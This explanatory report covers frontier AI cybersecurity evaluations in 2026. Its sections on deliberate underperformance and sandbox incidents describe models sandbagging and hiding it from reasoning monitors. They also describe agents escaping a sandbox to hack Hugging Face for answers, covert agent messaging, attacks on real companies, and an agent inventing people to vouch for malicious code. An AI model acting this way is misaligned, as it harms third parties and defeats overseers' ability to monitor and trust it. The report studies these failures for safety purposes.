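A small suite of short tasks can't reliably predict how often a model would complete a whole attack, because small differences in the success rate per step compound over many steps. If an attack has n steps and the model succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of finishing is pⁿ. For the 32 steps of The Last Ones, a success rate of 95% per step gives a 19% chance of finishing, and 99% gives 72%. A suite of a few dozen tasks can't reliably distinguish 95% from 99%.

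Retries can make a model's true chance of completing an attack much higher. If a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time and can retry each failed step once with the same chance of success, it will get past 99.75% of steps and finish about 92% of attacks. This works only if the model can tell that it has failed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that, on a set of difficult academic questions, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when they didn't. Attackers often learn this immediately, for example when they try a stolen password.

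Retries can also make the true chance lower than pⁿ. A failed exploit may crash the server the attacker needs, and repeated wrong passwords may lock an account or alert the defenders. Steps a model could complete in isolation then become harder or impossible.

Alternative routes can also both raise and lower a model's chance of success. If a network has two separate routes to the goal and a model has a 19% chance on each, it has about a 34% chance of completing at least one. But more possible routes usually mean more dead ends, and a model can use up its budget on one of them. A short task doesn't test for this risk because the evaluators have already chosen the target.

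An average success rate can also hide steps that a model usually fails. A model could average 95% across 32 steps by always completing 30 of them and completing each of the other two one time in five. Its chance of finishing the whole task would be 4%, not the 19% it would be if every step had a 95% success rate.

April results from the AI Security Institute suggest that some steps in The Last Ones range are much harder than others. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the attempt, that average would imply a success rate of just over 95% per step, and about 22% of attempts would reach the end. But no model finished the range before Mythos Preview. A few hard steps may have stopped Opus repeatedly, although the token limit could also have ended some attempts.

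Another AISI range, Doing Life, has 23 steps and somewhat stronger defences, including antivirus software on every machine. GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished. If it had a 95% chance of completing each of the last two steps, about nine in ten of the attempts that reached step 21 would have succeeded. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports similar weaknesses on other ranges, where current systems struggled with long chains of steps after breaking in and their results varied greatly between runs.

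Real attacks don't always need so many steps. In another experiment by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a model found a way for an ordinary user of a computer system to reach other users' work and data. AISI says the attack combined five independent steps and cost under £150 in tokens to find. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, a five-step attack would succeed 77% of the time.

The best remedy is to test whole attacks as well as their parts and record where each attempt fails. Evaluators can then start a new attempt just before a difficult step to learn whether the model lacks the skill or only ran out of budget.

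### Deliberate underperformance

All these tests rely on the model trying to do well. A model that expects a high score to have unwelcome consequences might answer badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes did this to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal.

Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 in scenarios indicating that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two versions of a question-answering test, and 99.6% on a third test where it had an incentive to score below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo had tested that did not sandbag on any of these tasks.

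GPT-5.5's high score is reassuring, but it could mean either that the model is not inclined to sandbag or that it behaved well because it recognised what Apollo was looking for. When the model had an incentive to do badly on the third test, 52% of its samples contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none when the incentive was absent. In some cases, it explicitly called the exercise a sandbagging evaluation.

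Even if all the wrong answers came from samples in which GPT-5.5 showed no suspicion of being tested, it would have answered about 99% of the questions in those samples correctly. This helps somewhat, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated such awareness in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, but cautioned that Sol might only have been showing its awareness less. Gooding reports that the figure for Astra was 41.1% or 50.6%, depending on the reasoning setting. Given this awareness and only three days of testing, Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment.

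In one test, OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and the model lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

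A drop of 16 points could move a model across a threshold. Short exercises may be especially vulnerable to deliberate underperformance, since a small system with a hidden flag is easy to recognise as a test. More realistic tasks would help, as would comparing versions of the model. If a little extra training on similar tasks produced a sudden large improvement, the model might have been underperforming on purpose. But few outside evaluators have the access needed to retrain a model.

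### The case for small suites

Small suites are cheap enough to run on every checkpoint, so a developer can see whether new training has changed a particular skill. Evaluators can also give several models the same tasks under the same conditions. When METR added tasks and moved to new testing software, it retested models to keep their scores comparable.

A small suite can cover more kinds of weakness than a single range. The Last Ones has 32 steps but only one network, while AISI's exercises cover dozens of separate systems. Short tasks also help explain why a model fails. Astra still fails about 40% of the time in Irregular's long scenarios, and its low evasion score on the short tasks suggests a possible reason.

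Evaluators can skip harder tests when a model scores low on simpler ones. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on widely used software and found the model could not produce working exploits of critical severity. It did not repeat the test for the two smaller models in the series, Terra and Luna. Both were less capable overall and had scored lower than Sol on simpler tests such as the capture-the-flag set, so OpenAI concluded they were below its Critical threshold too.

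This reasoning holds only if a dangerous attack depends on the skills in the suite, the evaluators made a serious effort to elicit those skills, and the model was trying. If a model failed all 63 of OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks under those conditions, its true success rate on similar tasks would probably be below 6%. The model would be unlikely to find and exploit a subtle flaw in a modern browser. It might still do damage without that skill, for example by trying stolen passwords on many accounts.

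High scores on short tasks are a reason to run longer tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) first adapted public capture-the-flag challenges, then built its own ranges because the challenges lacked realism, complexity and defensive monitoring (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). The table lists the conclusions each kind of test can support if the evaluators have ruled out the faults described above.

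| Test | What a high score supports | What a low score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Short exercises | The model has particular skills that an attack may require | The model is unlikely to manage attacks that depend on those skills |
| Known vulnerabilities | It can turn a described flaw in this kind of software into a working attack | It would probably need expert help to do so |
| Ranges and long scenarios | It can complete a whole attack on a similar network with similar defences | It can't reliably complete such attacks within the budget tested |
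| Real products | It can break into those products in the configuration tested | It can't reliably break into those products within the budget tested, but others may be easier |

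## Keeping dangerous tests from causing harm

Evaluators test how well a model can hack by switching off its filters, giving it attack tools and a target, and leaving it to work for hours without help. This makes the result more informative but also removes most of what would stop the model from attacking someone else's systems. Evaluators therefore run these tests in a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring a model.

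Isolating a model from the internet makes a test less realistic, because real attackers go online to download tools, read documentation and study their victims. Without that access, the model may do worse in the test than it would if a criminal were using it. But if an evaluator connects the sandbox to the internet, a mistake can harm people who never agreed to take part.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that models had acted against real organisations during tests. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed sandbox, Anthropic's models were in an environment that was open by mistake, and AISI had opened its environment on purpose.

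### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running the ExploitGym hacking tasks without the filters used in its public products. Most of the agents that caused the trouble ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could install software through an OpenAI-hosted package service that could reach the internet.

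According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. Stuck agents exploited unknown flaws in the package service to get online and used the service to leave messages for one another. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the unsolved 198. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its production systems.

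Much of this effort could not have raised the agents' scores. Many already had the correct flag, but they had read online that the marking software also checked whether a model had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check this.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and its staff linked the alert to the attack the next day.

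OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised them that they did not need to stop it. After the agents' activity crashed the package service on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the service and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were online again the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their independent review did not cover the decisions made in May and June.

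OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, knowing what to look for, and staff who receive an alert may still let a run continue, as they did in June. OpenAI has therefore changed both its monitoring and its rules for responding to alerts. It now monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involve tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

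### Irregular's misconfigured environment

Irregular built capture-the-flag exercises for Anthropic in which each model's prompt described a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the companies, the connection was open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models affected real systems. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application, but stopped once it identified the target as real.

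Nobody noticed the intrusions at the time, and Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. A failure this rare would probably not appear in a few hundred trial runs, but a developer that runs this many tests should expect it. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests, notified Irregular and tried to reach the three organisations. The two it reached had not detected the intrusions.

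Anthropic's search had also missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, the company found a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Other developers had similar incidents. A column in SC Media reports that an OpenAI model attacked a real website during an Irregular test, again because a fictional name matched a real one. According to the column, Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one problem in a single scenario, fixed it and notified those affected. Anthropic, however, says that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that a Meta model reached real systems through a test environment,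 but does not identify who built the environment.

Anthropic first called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", partly because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in a later assessment. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the original run and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A correctly sealed environment would have prevented the harm, but Anthropic now also blames the model's recklessness and its biased reading of the evidence.

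### UK AISI's open connection

AISI compared two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It switched off the developers' cyber filters and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case described in AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

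Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would behave this way again, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

AISI had put no security barrier between the agents and the internet. It says it had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. The agents also had no instructions to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

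AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and ended every run within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The alert came from general network monitoring, as AISI wasn't monitoring the test itself. AISI then told GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, helped to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted others affected.

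### Safer procedures

AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic have all changed how they run dangerous tests. The most detailed rules are in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which covers outside evaluators as well as the company's own staff. Together, the changes amount to a procedure with five steps:

1. Justify any internet access. AISI no longer grants it by default. Anthropic wants a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and asks evaluators to verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, offline and under close human supervision.
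2. Check that the task is solvable as intended. In all three cases, at least some agents had been unable to reach the intended target or answer, and had looked for one elsewhere.
3. State what is out of scope. Anthropic recommends an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", over a claim that there is no access. An instruction still applies if someone has configured the network wrongly, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated.
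4. Monitor the test while it runs. The monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, end any run that goes out of scope, and alert a person.
5. Review past runs and notify anyone affected.

The check for solvability is hard to apply to the most realistic tests. Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges and AISI's Zero Energy range have no planted route to a solution, so evaluators may not know in advance whether one exists. They also need some tasks that no current model can solve, or models will soon saturate the test. For these tasks, it matters more that the model can give up safely. OpenAI says it is training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible.

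Monitors that rely on a model's reasoning can also fail. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the old transcripts, the new ones that block actions during a run caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads the reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. Checks on network traffic don't have this weakness, since a connection to a real address is visible whatever the model writes about it.

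Reviewing old runs is easier if evaluators have kept good records. The SC Media column proposes a dated record of each run's environment version, actual network access and active safeguards. With such records, Anthropic could have looked up which runs were connected to the internet. Instead, it had to search its transcripts for signs of internet access, and its first search missed a set of them. The column also argues that an evaluator should warn every customer whose tests used a faulty environment, even if someone else's test revealed the fault.

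Notification is still largely voluntary. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Mackenzie Arnold's view that even the Hugging Face attack seemingly would not be a reportable incident under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois. The victims of a badly run test may therefore depend on the evaluator choosing to tell them.

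### A pause, new conditions and a simulated attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped the affected tests on 28 July and cut off internal access to its most capable models. Its 1 October update covers the recent security changes to its evaluations and "the work that remains". AISI has resumed testing on cyber ranges and published its Zero Energy results in December.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models too. By the end of August it had resumed them, after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its rules. If an evaluator's test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must first determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope. OpenAI has been less specific in public. It said on 7 August that it would give its outside testers "recommended security controls" for higher-risk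 work.

AISI has also shown that it can study dangerous behaviour without a live connection. On 28 September, it published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people trust and install, as the agent in July tried to do. This time AISI simulated the whole setting, so even a successful attack could not reach a real project or its maintainer. AISI found that Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

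OpenAI reports that in its own tests Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be correct, because a model can break restrictions less often overall and still do worse in one situation where the incentive to break them is strong. OpenAI's average would then poorly predict how Astra behaves in a long hacking task. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable in every setting.

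Simulated tests have their own weakness, because they cannot easily show how a model that recognizes the simulation would treat a real target. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might hold back against a real target, or they might wrongly decide that it was simulated too, as Mythos 5 did in the original incident.

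### The cost to outside testing

Some evaluators think sealing every test would leave too much unknown. In a Bloomberg story that Claims Journal republished, Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argued that evaluators need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He and others have suggested controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Lahav's company sells such tests and was responsible for the misconfigured environment, so he has a stake in how testing is done. But he is right that a model may perform differently without resources that every attacker has, so a developer that relied only on sealed tests might release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

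The people put at risk by open tests have no say in them and may never learn of them. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security firm SentinelOne warned that there may be other victims nobody knows about. Anthropic's late discovery of the January incident supports his warning.

As a compromise, AISI is building detailed network controls into its cyber ranges so that agents can reach little beyond what a test requires. This is safer than an open connection, but OpenAI's package service was also meant to provide only limited access, and OpenAI's agents used it to reach the whole internet. If agents need only particular tools, evaluators could copy those tools into the sandbox before the test and close the connection. For research on a target, they could supply saved web pages. Neither substitute works if the test depends on live services, and a model may search for something the evaluators did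 not anticipate.

The new rules also give developers more influence over the tests of their own models. A company that can refuse internet access on safety grounds could also cite safety to block a test likely to embarrass it. There is no evidence in these cases that Anthropic has done so, and its rules also apply to its own staff. Evaluators could make such refusals easier to judge by publishing which tests they had to drop or change, along with the developer's stated reasons.

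Time may be a larger problem than the rules. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports one source's estimate that outside evaluators used to have about five weeks with a model before release and now sometimes have only five days. If checking the sandbox and the tasks takes two of those days, the evaluator loses 40% of its testing time. Developers could avoid much of this loss by letting evaluators prepare their environments with an earlier checkpoint of the model. Evaluators would then need to repeat only the escape test and the final network check when the release candidate arrived.

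## Reading the reports and deciding on release

Before releasing a model, a developer has to combine the results of its capability and safeguard tests to decide whether the risk that remains after all protections is small enough. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes four combinations of results and what each implies.

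| Abilities without safeguards | Harmful requests with safeguards on | What Bowen and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Model consistently refuses | Probably safe, even with open weights |
| Not dangerous | Model often complies | May be safe, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous | Model consistently refuses | May be safe as a restricted service on the developer's servers, but not with open weights |
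| Dangerous | Model often complies | Not ready for release in any form |

Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely published test results both with and without safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous abilities only with its safeguards in place, although customers could remove them from some versions by retraining. Meta summarized its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence and did not say whether the safeguards were on.

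Real models are harder to sort because they vary in how dangerous they are and how often they refuse. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper and less capable alternative to GPT-6 Astra that it rated High in cybersecurity, not Critical. OpenAI reports that Sol refused 79.8% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 91.5% for Astra. Sol could still be safer, since an attacker who gets past its refusals gains less. But OpenAI doesn't estimate the remaining risk for either model, so readers can't check whether Sol's lower capability makes up for its lower refusal rate.

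### Who decides, and what they can choose

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, receives an internal report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and a committee of the board can review it. Outside evaluators supply evidence but have no vote.

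The company's leaders can release the model to everyone, limit who may use it or what they may do with it, delay its release, or keep it internal. They can also combine these options. For example, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners in April so they could strengthen their defences before wider release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

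A model kept inside the company still poses risks. Employees can misuse it, thieves can steal its weights, and the model may act outside its instructions, as OpenAI's agents did in July. OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards for Astra even before any customer could use it.

### Astra's route to release

OpenAI was already tightening its controls because of the Hugging Face attack when it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then resumed smaller runs under stricter rules. A large training run for future versions of Astra stayed on hold until 28 August.

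On 1 September, OpenAI announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later it released the model with limits on hacking. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to defenders through Daybreak Blue. Other users got a version that blocks such work.

The red-teaming results were mostly favourable, but OpenAI's own testers had found new jailbreaks. The company was still testing its fixes when it published the system card, and on 1 September it was still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards.

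OpenAI was therefore relying partly on fixing weaknesses after release, with a response team on duty around the clock. That is reasonable for a model that runs on the company's own servers, provided the team notices a new jailbreak before someone does serious damage with it. OpenAI published the detailed evidence only on the day of release, so the public could not use it to challenge the decision beforehand.

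### How to judge an evaluation report

Two sets of recommendations help readers decide how much a published result proves. OpenAI issued one in May 2026 for outside evaluators. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents the other, a checklist developed with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The checklist covers question sets and similar tests in chemistry and biology, though most of it would suit cybersecurity too. It grades how clearly a developer describes a test, so a poor test that is described clearly can still earn a high grade.

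Together with the case for reporting results with and without safeguards, these recommendations suggest eight checks:

1. Find the claim. OpenAI distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models. An estimate of what a model can do needs the strongest setup a capable user would have.
2. Identify the exact version tested, including the older models in any comparison. In Astra's system card, OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.
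3. Check which safeguards were on. OpenAI's charts of Astra's hacking ability on 1 September showed the model with Daybreak Blue access, which most customers don't have.
4. Look for the harness and the token budget. If scores were still rising when the budget ran out, the result is a lower bound on the model's ability.
5. Find the baseline, such as human experts, people with only the internet, or an older model. Check that the people and the models took the same test.
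6. See how the evaluators looked for cheating, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance, and whether they adjusted the score for what they found.
7. Count the failures. A report should give the number of attempts behind each success and list any tests the evaluators could not finish.
8. Note what the developer withheld and why, and whether anyone independent has seen it.

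UK AISI's contribution to Astra's system card is a good example of reporting unfinished work. The institute examined whether people could monitor Astra by reading its reasoning. It disclosed that it had little time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. It also found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing during long simulated cyberattacks. Without these details, a reader might have taken the lack of agent results to mean that the institute had found nothing wrong.

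If a detail could help an attacker, STREAM recommends that the developer leave it out of the report, show it to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. It also recommends that developers report how much time they had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

### How reports have measured up

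*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were chosen because they were among the most detailed available. For eight of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in full. For another eight, the best report met it only in part, and no report met any of the other seven. For example, no company published a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or stated what results would have proved its conclusions wrong.

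The omissions could change a reader's conclusions. OpenAI gave o3 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question had one right answer. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio later required models to pick every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement. OpenAI used the harder format for Astra.

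Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with people. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so they show what companies chose to disclose without a common standard. Grading them took some judgement. To limit its effect, Reed and colleagues had two people grade most tests separately and asked the companies to comment.

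### Two accounts of Irregular's tests

OpenAI summarised Irregular's tests of Astra in the system card, and Irregular published its own account.

| Check | OpenAI's summary | Irregular's own page |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Astra outperforms GPT-5.6 Sol | The same, and Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems" |
| Version | No checkpoint named | No checkpoint named |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Not stated |
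| Harness and token budget | Not stated, but no public internet access | Not stated |
| Baseline | Sol, except on the short tasks | Sol, on all three sets of tests |
| Validity checks | None described | Reproduced a database flaw in several versions, but no described check for cheating or refusals |
| Failures | No success on fully hardened targets or on the seven Elite challenges | The same without the number of Elite challenges, plus success rates at each level of difficulty |
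| Withheld | Technical details of the flaws | Technical details of the flaws |

The most important omission in OpenAI's summary is that Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox for the attack. The summary lists browsers among the products in which Astra found and used unknown flaws, so someone who read only the summary would think the attack was more dangerous than it was.

OpenAI also left out Irregular's overall judgement that Astra could threaten real systems. This probably did not make Astra look safer, because OpenAI had already given the model its highest rating. But readers of the system card don't learn that an outside firm had independently reached a worrying conclusion.

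OpenAI's summary includes details missing from Irregular's page, such as the number of Elite challenges. OpenAI also gives a figure for the lower cost of successful runs with Astra, while Irregular writes only that they were "substantially less expensive".

OpenAI's and Irregular's accounts are hard to match on one of the flaws. OpenAI describes a cloud-based database whose data a user could read and change without logging in. Irregular describes an open-source database on which an attacker could run commands. The two accounts may refer to the same flaw or to different ones.

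Neither company gives the number of attempts per challenge or the token budget. Astra's 86 successes out of 226 would indicate greater capability if it had one try at each challenge than if it had ten. In May, OpenAI had asked outside evaluators to report these details, subject to security and confidentiality, but disclosing a token budget seems unlikely to help an attacker.

Together, the two accounts are good evidence that Astra is better than Sol at attacking real products, if Irregular tested both models under the same conditions. They can't establish the most Astra could do. Neither company states whether the safeguards were on, so the accounts also don't show what a criminal could get from the public version.

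### Why open weights change the decision

If someone publishes a jailbreak for Astra, OpenAI can tighten the model's filters the next day. A developer that makes a model's weights public cannot recall the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards, so the decision to release the weights depends almost entirely on what the model can do without safeguards.

The developer also has to allow for improvements other people will make to the model. Someone may retrain it on specialist data, build a better harness, or run it with a budget no tester could afford. A company that hosts its own model can retest it when a new technique appears and restrict access if necessary. A company that releases the weights has to leave a safety margin for techniques nobody has invented yet, and current tests are little help in deciding how large it should be.

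Developers often argue that a release adds little risk if similar models are already available. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released with open weights in August 2025, is an example. On questions about tacit biological knowledge, it scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's leading closed model. Zhang notes that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well. But OpenAI concluded in its study that the release could still add biological capabilities beyond those already available.

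The argument is sound for a single release, but less so for a series of them. If every developer compares its model with the best one already available, each can add a small amount of risk and the total can grow large. The comparison also depends on a score, and two models may score equally well on a set of questions even though one is much easier to retrain for harmful work.

Open weights also have benefits. Independent researchers can examine the model closely, defenders can run it on private data without sending it to a company, and more people have control over the technology. Supporters argue that having more people look for software flaws makes everyone safer. Zhang doubts this holds in cybersecurity, because an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them. He cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking attackers would gain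 more, at least in the short term.

A developer can reduce the uncertainty by first offering the model as a hosted service, then releasing the weights after seeing how people try to misuse it. But a hosted model can still lose its safeguards if customers are allowed to retrain it. Bowen and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past companies' checks on retraining.

### What the law requires

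By December 2026, several laws required developers to test models or publish information about their tests, but none required an outside evaluator's approval before release.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign | Signatories bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions |
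| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Large developers publish their risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| New York's RAISE Act | Main duties begin on 1 January 2027 | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| Illinois's AI safety law | Audit duty begins in 2028 | Independent audits |
| US government tests | Voluntary | Developers may give the government early access to models |

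Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, a developer may use its own staff for the required evaluations. A company that signs the code of practice also agrees to have qualified outsiders evaluate its model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. A company that doesn't sign still has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

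California's law mainly requires disclosure. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code applies its fuller requirements to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. By the time such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The company may remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow.

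New York's law was not yet fully in force in December, although WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) that developers had to register from November. Illinois's audits will come even later, but they will be compulsory.

The state rules may not last. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported in June that members of both parties in Congress had circulated a draft law that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

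### The American government's tests

The federal government relies on voluntary agreements to test models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five major American developers now give the government's testing centre early access to their models. The centre has completed more than 40 assessments but still has no permanent basis in law. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* adds that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and that specialists from other agencies may join the testing. Such versions are useful for measuring capability, but testing a model without safeguards can't show how well the public is protected.

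An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a separate programme for cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), the order asks developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The White House had earlier considered 90 days. CBS News describes the 30 days as coming before release. If partners receive a model weeks before the public does, Mondaq's version would give the government an earlier look.

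The order directs several agencies to create classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision on which models the programme covers. The tests may draw on the testing centre's existing work, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The order rules out compulsory licences or approvals, but Mondaq suggests that companies may find it hard to refuse because refusing could damage their reputations and invite national security scrutiny.

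Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House completed the framework in August but withheld the document, the measures it would use and the starting date.

### Should test methods be secret?

Some secrecy improves a test because it helps prevent contamination. Publishing tasks built around real weaknesses in power stations or banks could also guide attackers. A government may know from intelligence work which weaknesses its enemies are looking for, and using that knowledge in a public test would give it away.

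A column in the news outlet Semafor offers another justification, arguing that the tests' real use is to give the American government a head start in understanding what new models can do. The column says this knowledge is valuable for both attack and defence, and that a government would want to keep it private anyway. It also suggests there is little to hide so far, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

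One argument against secrecy is that it weakens trust. The same column concedes that nobody accepts secret methods for approving medicines or testing cars, and that secrecy does not inspire confidence in the government's ability to evaluate models. Even careful evaluators also make mistakes, and outsiders can't find them in a test they can't see. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that an evaluation's design, scoring and difficulty must be clear, and ideally open to inspection, for its results to guide decisions about risk.

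Secrecy could also hide a conflict of interest. The NSA both breaks into foreign computer systems and helps protect American ones. If a model finds an unknown flaw during a classified test, the agency might prefer to use it before telling the software's maker, and the public would have no way to know.

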